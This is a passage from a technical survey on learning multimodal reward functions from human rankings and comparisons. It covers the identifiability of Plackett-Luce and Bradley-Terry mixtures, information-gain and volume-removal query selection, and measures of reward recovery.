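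*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) extends the method to incomplete answers, such as a person's top two items or their favourite from a small set. Both papers demonstrate the method only for two modes. It also needs the same events to recur often enough for their frequencies to be meaningful. An active learner might collect 15 rankings, each of a different set of six trajectories with 720 possible orders, so almost no events would recur.

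### How many modes?

All these methods need the number of modes, M, in advance. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that M may be hard to know, and propose fitting models with several values of M to find the right one. The comparison has to use held-out rankings, because a model with more modes can always fit the training data at least as well.

The paper's simulation with five true modes also shows what happens when M, the number of modes in the fitted model, is wrong. The simulated experts ranked six trajectories at a time, drawn from a set of 1,110, each described by three features. Over 100 runs, the models with five and seven modes predicted rankings best. The three-mode model was not significantly worse, and only the single-reward model was.

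This is reassuring for prediction. A model with too many modes can give the extra ones tiny shares or make them duplicates, while one with too few can leave out the rarest. If the five shares came from the uniform prior, as in the paper's other simulations, the two smallest would total only 13% of answers on average, so a three-mode model could miss both and still predict well.

But the result also counts against the proposal to find M by trying several values. If three, five and seven modes predict about equally well, the scores cannot reliably be used to identify five as the true number. Good prediction also does not mean that the learned rewards are right. The researchers could not compare the weights in this test, because their error measure requires equal numbers of true and learned modes. A model that misses a mode behind 4% of the answers could predict the other 96% well, but it would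 be of little use to someone whose preference belongs to that mode.

A Dirichlet process prior, which Choi and Kim used for demonstrations, lets the number of modes, M, depend on the data. Under this prior, each new answer joins an existing mode with probability proportional to the number of answers already there, or starts a new mode with probability proportional to a constant c. The designer still has to choose c, but this is a softer assumption than fixing M. The expected number of modes under the prior grows with the number of answers. With c = 1, it is about 3.3 after 15 answers and 7.5 after 1,000.

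### Features, linearity and noise

Suppose some users dislike a noisy arm, and the model has no feature for noise, which tends to increase with speed. The reward learned from their answers will penalize speed instead, and the robot may slow down in situations where moving fast makes no noise. Adding more modes will not correct this, because every mode uses the same features.

The assumption of linearity is easier to relax. Bıyık writes the same likelihood for any reward function with adjustable parameters, and the model draws modes and rankings as before. Fitting becomes harder, however. With thousands of reward parameters, Metropolis-Hastings has a far larger space to explore, and the M-step may have local maxima of its own.

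Bıyık's version also multiplies every reward by a rationality coefficient β, which is higher for people who choose more consistently. All experts share one β, but this restricts the model very little when rewards are linear and weights can be any size, because only the product of β and ω affects the probabilities. An expert with a weight of 2 who is half as consistent as the others gets the same probabilities as an expert with a weight of 1 and the usual consistency. This limits how the weights can be interpreted, because the model cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. Two people who want the same thing can also end up in separate modes, with weights that differ only in size, although the robot should do the same for both. If a method fixes the length of the weights, as some robot-learning methods do, sharing one β assumes that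 everyone is equally consistent, which is a serious restriction.

The mixture also draws the mode for each answer independently of the previous mode. That suits a study in which two people take turns at random, but an impatient driver will probably still be impatient at the next question. For such cases, Bıyık describes a separate model that learns both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between modes. In each query, the person watches an opening scene, chooses between two continuations, and then chooses again from the point where the preferred one ends. These successive choices provide evidence of how the person's preferences change with the situation, which isolated rankings cannot provide.

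## Which answers reveal the separate rewards

Suppose half of all answers come from experts with weights ω and half from experts with exactly opposite weights, −ω. If trajectory A is worth x more than trajectory B to the ω experts, it is worth x less to the others. Across all the answers, A beats B with probability

½ × σ(x) + ½ × σ(−x) = ½

because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. Every comparison is a coin flip, whichever trajectories the system shows and however strongly people feel. Experts who did not care at all would give the same answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this example to prove that anonymous comparisons cannot always reveal how preferences vary across a population.

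The groups don't have to be equal. In the L-M-R example, where the +2 expert has a share of 60%, the probability for two trajectories whose feature differs by d is

0.6 × σ(2d) + 0.4 × σ(−2d) = 0.2 × σ(2d) + 0.8 × ½

The right-hand side describes a population in which 20% of the answers come from the +2 expert and 80% from people who are indifferent. Both populations have two modes, so setting M = 2 does not distinguish them. Yet the robot should treat them differently. If most people are indifferent, it can choose R for everyone and nobody will mind, but in the split population R is the worst outcome for the expert who gives 40% of the answers.

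### Strict and generic identifiability

A mixture is identifiable if only one set of rewards and shares fits the answer probabilities. Two sets count as the same if they differ only in how the modes are numbered or by a constant added to a whole reward. Strict identifiability requires a unique solution for every possible set of rewards and shares. Generic identifiability allows exceptions of measure zero, so rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception. The coin-flip example needs exactly opposite weights, so it rules out strict identifiability from pairs but not generic identifiability. Both definitions assume unlimited answers, so neither determines how many answers a system needs.

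Zhao and colleagues prove that M modes are not strictly identifiable from full rankings of 2M − 1 or fewer items. In their counterexamples, every item but one has the same value, so only the position of the remaining item is informative. That item has one unknown value in each of the M modes, and the modes' shares add M − 1 more unknowns, for a total of 2M − 1. But the frequencies of the item's 2M − 1 possible positions must add up to 1, so they supply only 2M − 2 independent numbers.

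For two modes and three items, A, B and C, their construction gives cases like this one. In one population, 20% of the answers come from a mode that ranks A first with probability 0.2, and 80% from a mode that does so with probability 0.6. In another, 70% come from a mode that ranks A first with probability 0.4, and 30% from a mode that does so with probability 0.8. All four modes give B and C equal rewards. Both populations rank A first 52% of the time, second 29.3% and last 18.7%, so no number of three-item rankings can tell them apart. With full rankings of four or more items, two modes are strictly identifiable.

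For larger mixtures, Zhao and colleagues prove a generic result. With K ≥ 6 items, M modes are generically identifiable from full rankings if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is the factorial. Six items cover 2! = 2 modes, and eight cover 3! = 6.

| Items ranked | Strict identifiability fails for | Generic identifiability proved for |
|---|---|---|
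| 6 | 4 or more modes | up to 2 modes |
| 7 | 4 or more modes | up to 2 modes |
| 8 | 5 or more modes | up to 6 modes |
| 10 | 6 or more modes | up to 24 modes |

Both columns apply to six modes and eight items, so ambiguous mixtures exist but have measure zero. Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five alternatives in Irish election data. Four modes are not strictly identifiable from five items, and the generic result covers only six or more items, so different blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

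These results assume that each answer ranks every item, which would leave an active learner with only one possible query. Myers and colleagues extend the generic result to queries of K trajectories from a larger pool. Suppose two different sets of rewards and shares gave the same ranking probabilities for every query. They would have to differ either in a share or in how much better one trajectory is than another under some mode. On a query that contains those two trajectories, answers would still follow a Plackett-Luce mixture, and the two sets of parameters would still differ. Full rankings of those K items would then have two solutions, which contradicts the original theorem.

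The bound covers the paper's usual setting of two modes and six trajectories per query, but not its simulation with five true modes, which also used six trajectories where the bound requires eight. The five modes may still have been recoverable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each of the five modes can assign any scores to six items, there are only 29 unknowns, far fewer than the 720 possible rankings.

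### Partial rankings

People often rank only part of a set or name only a favourite. Zhao and Xia prove that rankings of K items at a time cannot strictly identify M modes if K ≤ 2M − 1, however many items are in the pool. Pairs alone therefore cannot strictly identify two modes, and neither can three-item rankings alone. Four-item rankings strictly identify two modes if the answers cover every set of four. Zhao and Xia leave open when three or more modes are strictly identifiable.

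Two modes are also strictly identifiable if people only pick their favourite from sets of two, three and four items. These choices contain information about rankings. Someone picks B from the set B, C, D in two cases: B would come first among A, B, C and D, or A would come first and B second. Therefore

P(A first, B second) = P(B chosen from B, C, D) − P(B chosen from A, B, C, D)

The system can estimate both terms on the right from different people's choices, so it can learn how often A and B take the top two places without asking anyone for a ranking.

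### Are pairs enough?

Myers and colleagues use rankings because, they argue, comparison-based methods cannot extend to several rewards, since pairwise comparisons do not identify the modes in some cases. The coin flip is one such case, but the existence of these cases does not show that pairwise comparisons usually fail.

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that two Bradley-Terry modes over five or more items are generically identifiable from anonymous pairs, even when the shares are unknown. With n items, each mode has n − 1 free scores and the shares add one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one probability. Five items is the minimum because four give only six probabilities for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine.

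However, having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution. Zhang and colleagues turn the equations into polynomials and prove that if one suitably typical case has exactly two solutions, the true mixture and its copy with the modes renumbered, then almost every case does. They use computer algebra to check one case, in which the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one mode and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, with shares of 0.3 and 0.7. For larger sets, they add items one at a time. Once the share and the scores of five items are known, linear equations give the scores of each new item.

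Pairwise comparisons are not enough for strict identifiability, but they are enough for generic identifiability, at least with two modes. The proof does not cover three or more modes and gives no estimate of how many answers a system would need.

### What linear rewards change

Both generic results let each item's score vary independently. A linear reward doesn't allow this. In the five-mode simulation, for example, three weights per mode determined the scores of all 1,110 trajectories. The score lists that linear rewards can produce have measure zero among all possible score lists, so in principle every linear reward could be an exception to the generic results.

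A separate argument settles the matter for pairs. With linear rewards, the model is a mixture of logistic regressions, where the input is the difference in features, d. Subtracting ½ from the probability that A wins gives

P − ½ = Σ_m α_m × [σ(ω_m·d) − ½]

Each bracket changes sign when ω_m does, so a mode at −ω cancels an equal share at ω. When no two modes have equal or opposite weights, no combination of the other modes' curves can reproduce any one mode's curve. If the feature differences vary freely, even unlimited comparisons therefore determine only the share at each ω minus the share at −ω.

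When no two modes are opposite and none is indifferent, these net shares add up to 1, so there can be no hidden groups that cancel out. Any finite number of linear modes is therefore generically identifiable from anonymous pairs.

The conclusion changes if weights vary continuously from person to person. For every ω, a bell-shaped spread has some people near ω and some near −ω, and pairwise comparisons reveal only the difference in size between these two groups. Many other spreads would produce the same answers, so Chidambaram and colleagues' negative result applies fully to a continuous population. Their algorithm assumes a finite number of types, which rarely cancel exactly, although they acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum.

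Even with a finite number of modes, experts near an exception are very hard to identify from pairwise comparisons in practice. If the −2 expert's weight were −1.9 instead, the two experts would no longer be exact opposites, and pairs would identify them in theory. But a population with 20% of answers from a weight of 2.2 and 80% from indifferent people would still match every pairwise probability to within 0.0006. Even if the system always used the most informative feature difference, it would need about five million comparisons to favour the true population over this one by 20 to 1. If it asked people to pick their favourite of L, M and R instead, about 38 answers would be enough. M is the favourite in 12% of answers from the true population, because both experts prefer an extreme, and in 29% of answers from the mostly indifferent population.

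Myers and colleagues were therefore right to prefer rankings, but the stronger reason is the amount of data that pairs can require.

### Choosing among three

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend such three-way choices, on the basis of a theorem from econometrics by Fox and colleagues (2012). It states that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of linear weights, continuous or not, even if each person answers only once. The number of people must be unlimited, and three further conditions apply:

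- Extreme weights must be rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it, as they do for a normal distribution.
- The options' features must vary over an open region around zero.
- The weights of the person answering must be independent of the options on offer.

A robot with 351 recorded trajectories does not exactly meet the condition on features, because it has a finite list of feature vectors and some features, such as the shelf, are either 0 or 1. Active learning meets the independence condition if the system uses earlier answers to choose each query and then draws a new person at random, but not if it tailors queries to one person's earlier answers and then treats all the answers as anonymous.

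Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on phrases that describe personality traits. They simulated three types of user, two of which had exactly opposite weights and made up 30% of users each. Each user answered one question. They then trained a separate language model for each inferred type and scored each true type using the model that suited it best. When users chose between two phrases, accuracy on the opposite types was 51.5% and 55.0%, close to guessing. When they chose among three, it was 58.4% for both. For the remaining type, pairs did slightly better, at 65.1% against 63.4%.

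The improvement is in the predicted direction but modest. Models trained with the true labels and plenty of data reached 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposite types. A three-way choice also generally provides more information than a comparison, so the test does not isolate the effect of identifiability.

### Linked answers

Rankings help because all the preferences in one ranking come from the same mode. Separate comparisons can help in the same way if the system records which ones share a mode.

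The simplest way to link answers is to ask one person the same question twice. In both the original split population and the mostly indifferent one, two different people disagree about R and L 48% of the time. But someone from the split population changes their answer 4% of the time, compared with 41% on average in the mostly indifferent population. A few dozen repeated questions would therefore distinguish the two populations, which no number of anonymous pairs could do.

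*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this result without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. For any single question, anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall balance between the two options. A 50-50 result could mean that everyone chooses at random, that two camps hold firm and opposite views, or that nobody has a preference but the system made them choose. No test based on those answers can reliably distinguish these cases, even though a designer might want to average out the noise in the first, personalise for each camp in the second, and ask a different question in the third.

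Lasting disagreement can be measured by asking each person the same question more than once. Saravanan and colleagues code the two answers as +1 and −1 and define lasting disagreement as the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. This equals twice the difference between how often two people's answers differ and how often one person's repeated answers differ. In the L-M-R example, it is 2 × (0.481 − 0.035) = 0.89 for the split population and 2 × (0.481 − 0.407) = 0.15 for the mostly indifferent one.

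Repeating a question does not show whether a person who answers inconsistently is choosing at random between real preferences or has no preference. To distinguish these cases, the system must let people decline to choose. In simulations where all three situations produced the same forced choices, a rule based on anonymous answers picked the right response about as often as chance. When repeated questions and the option to abstain were added, the rule reliably picked the right response.

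This is consistent with the positive results for pairs, which combine many questions and rely on the exact shape of the Bradley-Terry curve to tell modes apart. If real choices follow a slightly different curve, a system might fit modes that don't exist. Repeating a question avoids relying on the curve's shape but requires the noise in the two answers to be independent. If people remember their earlier answer and repeat it for consistency, disagreement will look more lasting than it is.

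With enough linked answers, a system could also learn each person's reward separately. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the log-odds of each comparison give one linear equation in the person's weights, so the comparisons must cover every direction in which the features vary. The banana task would need about a dozen different comparisons per person, and many more in practice, because a single answer gives only a noisy estimate of the log-odds. Reward models with thousands of features would need far more.

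Linking even a few comparisons to the same user can also help a system that must follow one policy for everyone. With two linked comparisons from each user, Shirali and colleagues can make a first-order correction that brings the policy closer to the best one for the users' average reward. That best policy cannot be identified from anonymous comparisons.

This assumes that linked answers share a mode, which becomes less likely the longer the system follows a person. In Myers and colleagues' LunarLander study, participants received one of two instructions at random before each query, so linking all of a participant's answers would have mixed the two tasks. Linking only the answers within a single ranking is safer, since a person's goal is unlikely to change while they order six trajectories. Myers and colleagues note that the person can also build the ranking from several pairwise comparisons,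 or by repeatedly picking the best remaining trajectory.

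## Choosing the next query

Rankings can identify the modes, but some rankings are far more useful than others. In the banana task, there are about 2.5 trillion ways to pick six of the 351 recorded trajectories, and each method had only 15 queries to learn from. The system therefore needs to estimate how much it will learn from each query before asking it. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard estimate for preference learning.

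### Information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an answer x with probability P(x), it is

H(x) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A 50-50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95-5 choice 0.29 bits, and a certain answer 0.

Let θ stand for everything the system wants to learn, meaning the weights of all the modes and their shares. The information gain of a query Q is the entropy of θ now minus its expected entropy after the answer. This equals the average of

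log₂ [ P(θ | x, Q) / P(θ) ]

over parameters θ drawn from the current posterior and answers x simulated from them. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the brackets equals P(x | Q, θ) / P(x | Q), where P(x | Q) is the system's prediction averaged over the posterior. Splitting the logarithm into two parts then gives

Information gain = H(x | Q) − E_θ[ H(x | Q, θ) ]

Here H(x | Q) is the entropy of the predicted answer. The term after the minus sign is the entropy that would remain if the system knew the parameters, averaged over the parameters it considers possible.

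Houlsby and colleagues use this version because it avoids calculating the entropy of the parameters. In the banana task with two modes, θ has 27 dimensions, which makes its entropy hard to estimate from samples without bias. The original definition would also require a new posterior for each of the 720 possible rankings of every candidate query, while the rearranged version requires only the current posterior and the probabilities of rankings.

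The robot that gives equal probability to weights of +1 and −1 on speed can show two trajectories that differ in speed by 0, 1 or 3 units.

| Difference in speed | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy if weight known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The robot cannot predict the answer to any of these queries, so the first term is always 1 bit. When the speeds are equal, knowing the weight would not help it predict the answer, because the person would choose at random. When the speeds differ by 3 units, the two weights give confident but opposite predictions. A good query is one where the robot is unsure of the answer but would be sure if it knew the parameters.

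### Zero bits from pairs, 0.14 from a ranking

Suppose the system is choosing between two hypotheses about a population, each with a prior probability of ½. Under the split hypothesis, half the answers come from an expert with a weight of +2 and half from one with a weight of −2. Under the indifference hypothesis, every expert has a weight of 0.

Under both hypotheses, the two answers to every pairwise comparison are equally likely. The predicted answer and the answer under each hypothesis therefore all have an entropy of 1 bit, and the information gain is 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0 for all three pairs.

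Rankings of L, M and R have different probabilities under the two hypotheses:

| Ranking | Split | Indifference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, M, L | 0.383 | 0.167 | 0.275 |
| L, M, R | 0.383 | 0.167 | 0.275 |
| Each of the other four | 0.059 | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| Entropy in bits | 2.021 | 2.585 | 2.444 |

The entropy of the predicted ranking is −2 × 0.275 × log₂ 0.275 − 4 × 0.113 × log₂ 0.113 ≈ 2.444 bits. The information gain is therefore

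2.444 − (2.021 + 2.585)/2 ≈ 0.141 bits

All of this information comes from whether M is ranked in the middle, which happens in 77% of rankings under the split hypothesis and 33% under indifference. If M is in the middle, the probability of a split rises from 0.5 to 0.70. Otherwise it falls to 0.26. The system starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so it would need more than seven such rankings to resolve it, even if none of their information overlapped. Asking only for a favourite would yield 0.05 bits.

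Having several modes also changes what the subtracted term in the formula measures. With a single reward, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, it measures how hesitant the person is. With several modes, it also includes uncertainty about who is answering. In the example, either expert in the split population would choose between L and R with 98% confidence, yet the comparison gives the system no information about the population.

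### Searching for a good ranking

Myers and colleagues estimate information gain by simulation:

1. Draw 100 settings of the weights and shares, θ₁ to θ₁₀₀, from the posterior.
2. For a candidate query, simulate one ranking xᵢ from each setting θᵢ.
3. Score the query by the average over i of log₂ [ P(xᵢ | Q, θᵢ) / P̄(xᵢ | Q) ], where P̄ is the average probability of that ranking across all 100 settings.
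4. Try other queries, and ask the one with the best score.

The score is high when the parameters that produced a ranking predict it much better than the other samples do. Label switching does not affect the score.

Each candidate requires 100 × 100 = 10,000 ranking probabilities. Summing over all 720 rankings instead would take 72,000, which is still feasible and would remove the randomness from step 2. Simulation becomes much more important for longer rankings, since ten trajectories have 3.6 million possible orders.

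Step 4 uses simulated annealing. The search starts from some query and repeatedly proposes replacing one of its trajectories with another. It accepts every improvement, and it sometimes accepts a worse query so that it does not get stuck at the first query that no single replacement improves. A number called the temperature controls how often it accepts a worse query. Myers and colleagues run ten searches of 30 steps each, starting at a temperature of 10 and multiplying it by 0.9 after each step. Their program adds up the scores of the 100 simulated rankings in natural logarithms. Under the standard acceptance rule, it would therefore accept a replacement that lowers the information gain by 0.14 bits about 37% of the time at first and almost never by the end.

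The searches examine about 300 of the 2.5 trillion possible queries, so they are unlikely to find the best one. The scores are also noisy, so picking the highest of 300 favours queries whose simulated rankings looked informative by chance. Both problems can make the queries less efficient than they would be in theory, but they don't bias the posterior, which depends only on the real answers.

### Volume removal

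Sadigh and colleagues chose queries by volume removal instead. After an answer, the system multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the probability that this candidate gave to the answer. The results add up to P(x | Q), which is less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Before the answer is known, the expected amount is

1 − Σ P(x | Q)²

This score depends only on the predicted probabilities of the answers, and it is largest when all the answers are equally likely. All three speed comparisons in the earlier table score 0.5, the maximum for a pair, including the one between identical speeds. If the predicted split between two clearly different trajectories were 70-30, that comparison would score 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, less than showing the same trajectory twice.

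Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of identical trajectories always maximises the volume removal objective. An answer about two identical trajectories halves the probability of every candidate, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 restores the original distribution. Volume removal has still worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisation, because the search often stops at a more useful query before it reaches the maximum. In a fixed collection of trajectories, near-duplicates score almost as well as exact copies, so the method tends to choose questions that people find hard to answer.

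Volume removal can also fail when the reward has several modes. In the example above, pairwise comparisons between L and R get the maximum score because the two camps' preferences cancel out, even though the answers provide no information about which hypothesis is true. In Myers and colleagues' LunarLander simulations, which used rankings, volume removal performed worse than choosing queries at random.

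### The cost of looking one query ahead

If the system had to choose all its queries before seeing any answers, it could pick them one at a time, always adding the query with the highest information gain. The resulting set would provide at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. This guarantee holds because information gain is submodular in this setting, meaning that adding queries to the set never makes another query more informative.

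An active learner sees each answer before choosing the next query, and an answer can make the next query more informative. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that a person's weight on speed is +1 rather than −1. A comparison between two trajectories that differ in speed by 3 units is expected to yield 0.17 bits of information. If the person unexpectedly picks the slower one, the probability of +1 drops to 49%, and repeating the comparison is expected to yield 0.72 bits. The guarantee for adaptive queries requires that no sequence of answers ever increases the information expected from a query.

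Bıyık and colleagues originally claimed a similar guarantee for their adaptive method. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a follow-up by mostly the same team, acknowledges that information gain has no such guarantee. Volume removal has one, but it applies to the volume before rescaling, so it is little indication of how much the system learns.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example where looking only one step ahead works very badly. There are 1,024 groups, each containing two hypotheses labelled 0 and 1, and the aim is to find the right group. One test reveals the label. Ten others each reveal one binary digit of the group's number, but the result is inverted for one of the two labels. Together these 11 tests identify the group, but none of them provides any information about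 it on its own. Other tests each check a single group. These provide a little information immediately, so the one-step method keeps choosing them and needs more than 500 tests on average.

The result is much better when the aim is to find the exact hypothesis and answers contain no noise. The one-step method then needs, on average, at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests as the best strategy, where p is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. For 2,048 equally likely hypotheses, this factor is 8.6. Noise brings back the problem of groups, because each hypothesis can produce many different sets of answers. Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) prove in *Sequential Information Maximization* that one-step selection is near-optimal if the possible outcomes remain sufficiently separated despite the noise. They also give examples where the outcomes are not sufficiently separated and the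 method picks uninformative tests.

A small version of this problem arises in the L-M-R example if the system can ask only for comparisons but can link two answers from one person. A first comparison of L and R gives 0 bits of information. Repeating it with the same person brings the total to 0.23 bits, because the person changes their answer 4% of the time under the split hypothesis and 50% under indifference. A system that looks only one query ahead would assign the first question no value. Scoring the two questions as a single query would fix this.

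The same problem affects the decision of when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, from each query's information gain, and stop when the best query's net value is negative. With linked comparisons, any positive cost would make this rule stop before the first query.

### Which mode, or which weights?

*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) separates learning which mode produced an answer from learning that mode's weights. Its system searches for good designs, such as chemical plants, that are expensive to evaluate and must be judged on at least four objectives. In each round, the system evaluates one new design and asks for a comparison between two designs it has already evaluated.

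Each mode has positive weights that add up to 1, so no two modes can have exactly opposite weights. The reward depends on whichever objective has the smallest ratio of value to weight, rather than on a weighted sum. The mixture has a Dirichlet process prior, cut off at a fixed maximum number of modes. The system fits the mixture to pairwise comparisons by variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form and is usually faster than sampling.

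For a candidate comparison, let p_k be the probability that mode k prefers the first design. The score for identifying the mode is

A_inter = H(Σ_k α_k p_k) − Σ_k α_k H(p_k)

It is high when each mode gives a confident answer and the modes disagree. The score for refining weights, A_intra, applies the ordinary information-gain formula to the weights of one mode, as if the system knew that this mode would answer. The final score is a weighted sum:

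A_hybrid = λ A_inter + (1 − λ) A_intra

In the tests, values of λ between about 0.3 and 0.5 gave the best results. The system refined weights before it had identified the right mode when λ was much smaller, and used too many queries to distinguish the modes when λ was much larger.

A_inter measures how much an answer reveals about which expert gave it, which differs from information gain about the population. For an even split between weights of +2 and −2, comparing L with R has an A_inter of 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 bits, because the answer almost always identifies the expert. Yet the same comparison provided 0 bits about whether the population was split or indifferent. Knowing who gave one anonymous answer does not reveal who will give the next, but it can help indirectly, since an answer that clearly belongs to one mode can refine that mode's weights without changing the others'.

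Identifying the mode is more useful when it persists across queries. In some tests, the simulated person kept the same mode with probability 0.8 after each query and otherwise drew a new one at random. But the fitted model treats each answer's mode as an independent draw, so it does not use this persistence to predict the next answer.

Dubey and colleagues measured regret, the gap in average utility between the best possible design and the best one found, with each mode weighted by its true share. Their method had a regret of 0.282, about 60% lower than the 0.697 of an earlier method that learns a single utility function. The two methods differ in both the preference model and the choice of queries, so this result does not isolate the benefit of better queries.

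Comparisons within the mixture model are more informative on that point. In a six-objective benchmark with persistent modes, queries chosen with a single average preference barely improved the estimates of the modes. Queries chosen to identify the mode reduced the error quickly at first, but the error then levelled off. Queries chosen to refine the weights reduced it more slowly and less reliably. A hybrid of the two had the lowest final error. However, the tests did not include ordinary information gain about all the weights and shares, the criterion Myers and colleagues use. The results therefore show that a system should take the modes into account when choosing queries, but not that splitting the score in two is the best way to do it.

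In a plant-design task with 10,000 simulated designs, the modes represented economic, environmental and health priorities, with shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The least common mode was the hardest to learn. The estimated shares settled after about 20 rounds, but the smallest was still slightly too low. When the number of true modes rose from two to six, learning was slower but final regret remained low. With only one true mode, the single-utility method performed best, as expected, though the mixture stayed competitive.

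These experiments used only simulated preferences, and the results come from only five runs, or three according to the supplement. Dubey and colleagues call testing with human decision-makers an important next step.

### Does every parameter matter?

Information gain measures how much a query reduces uncertainty about the parameters, whether or not they affect what the system will do. In the L-M-R example, once a person's weight is known to be positive, a robot will choose R for that person whether the weight is 2 or 3.

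In Houlsby and colleagues' simple correction, the designer chooses the parameters of interest, and the system averages its predictions over the others before calculating the subtracted term. This gives the information gain about the parameters of interest alone. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also uses information gain but directs it towards features whose weights are still uncertain. It assumes that the person will pay attention to those features, so the system favours trajectories that differ in them.

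Queries can also be scored by how much they help choose between policies. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts with the policies that could plausibly be the best, finds the two whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain, and asks the query that provides the most information about that difference. If every plausible policy visits a state equally often, the reward for that state cannot help choose between them, so the system does not need to learn it.

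Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define when two rewards are equivalent, for example when they predict the same answers or rank trajectories the same way. The system then chooses the query after which two rewards drawn from the posterior are expected to agree most closely. Remaining uncertainty between equivalent rewards does not lower a query's score.

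They compared this approach with information gain on three tasks, always learning in one setting and testing in another. One used artificial features whose distribution changed between the settings. Another had a simulated robot arm learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, then transferred the reward to a different arm. The third was to learn a reward for writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and test it on a philosophy forum. The new approach did better on all three, by up to 85%. But the answers were simulated, and in every case the new approach used knowledge of the second setting that information gain ignores, so the results are weaker evidence for tasks where the setting stays the same.

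Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead aim to predict the preferred item in every pair. Suppose one reward difference is estimated to lie between 1 and 5, and another between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that reduces overall uncertainty would query the first pair because its range is wider, even though every value in that range favors the same item. Zhao and Jun's method concentrates on the second pair, a near-tie where the preferred item is still unclear. In tests on real preference datasets and synthetic data, it required fewer labels than existing methods. The method suits a reward model that has to rank many similar responses correctly. But when a robot has to choose one trajectory, misordering two nearly equal options does little harm, and people find near-ties the hardest to judge.

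These alternatives all assume a single reward. Extending them to several requires deciding how the system will use the rewards. If it will run a separate policy for each mode, the modes' exact shares matter little, and the size of a weight matters only if it changes that mode's best trajectory. If it must follow one policy for everyone, both can change which policy is best. In the original L-M-R example, the average weight is 0.4 and R is the best compromise. If the −2 expert's weight were −4 instead, the average would be −0.4 and L would be best. A query that only refined the size of that weight would therefore be wasted if the system ran separate policies, but could change the robot's choice if it followed a single policy.

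## Measures of recovery and experimental results

Better queries should let a system learn more from the same number of answers. To test this, Myers and colleagues measure what the system has learned by the error in its weights, the quality of its predictions, and the reward that the resulting policies earn. Each measure misses some mistakes that would matter to a user.

### Error in the weights

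The most direct measure adds up the squared differences between the learned weights and the true ones:

Squared error = Σ_m ‖ω_m − ω̂_m‖²

Here ω_m is the true weight vector of mode m, and ω̂_m is the learned vector matched to it. The vectors must be matched because the modes are numbered arbitrarily. Suppose a system learns weights of −1.8 and 2.3 for the L-M-R experts, whose true weights are 2 and −2. The error is 32.9 in that order, but 0.13 with the two learned modes swapped. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest total error without trying all M! possibilities.

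The formula requires the true weights, so researchers can use it only with simulated experts. It also doesn't measure errors in the experts' shares. A system that learned both experts' weights perfectly but estimated their shares as 0.9 and 0.1, instead of 0.6 and 0.4, would have an error of zero.

Errors of the same size can have different consequences. Learning a weight of 3 instead of 2 adds 1 to the squared error, and so does learning −0.5 instead of 0.5. The first mistake doesn't change which trajectory the robot picks for that expert, but the second makes it pick L instead of R.

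Some errors in the learned weights do not affect how trajectories are ranked. In the banana task, three features mark the shelf, and exactly one of them equals 1 in any trajectory. Adding the same number to all three shelf weights changes every trajectory's reward by the same amount, so rankings cannot be used to detect the change. Under the normal prior that Myers and colleagues use, this ambiguity alone contributes an expected squared error of at least 1 per mode, even after unlimited rankings.

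### Predicting unseen rankings

Log-likelihood doesn't require knowing the true weights, so it can also be used with real people. The score is the average log-probability that the system's posterior assigns to people's rankings of random queries.

Even a perfect model cannot reach a log-likelihood of zero, because people's answers are noisy. In the L-M-R example, the true mixture would score −1.38 on average, the single weight of 0.233 would score −1.76, and guessing would score −1.79. With real people, nobody knows the best possible score, so log-likelihood can show which of two models predicts better but not how close either is to the truth.

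A good score also doesn't show that the modes are right. If the −2 expert gave 5% of the answers instead of 40%, a single reward with a weight of about 1.6 would score only 0.06 lower than the true mixture, even though it doesn't represent that expert at all. When Myers and colleagues compared one reward with two on people's LunarLander rankings, the standard error of the two-reward score was 0.18, three times that difference.

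### Reward earned by policies

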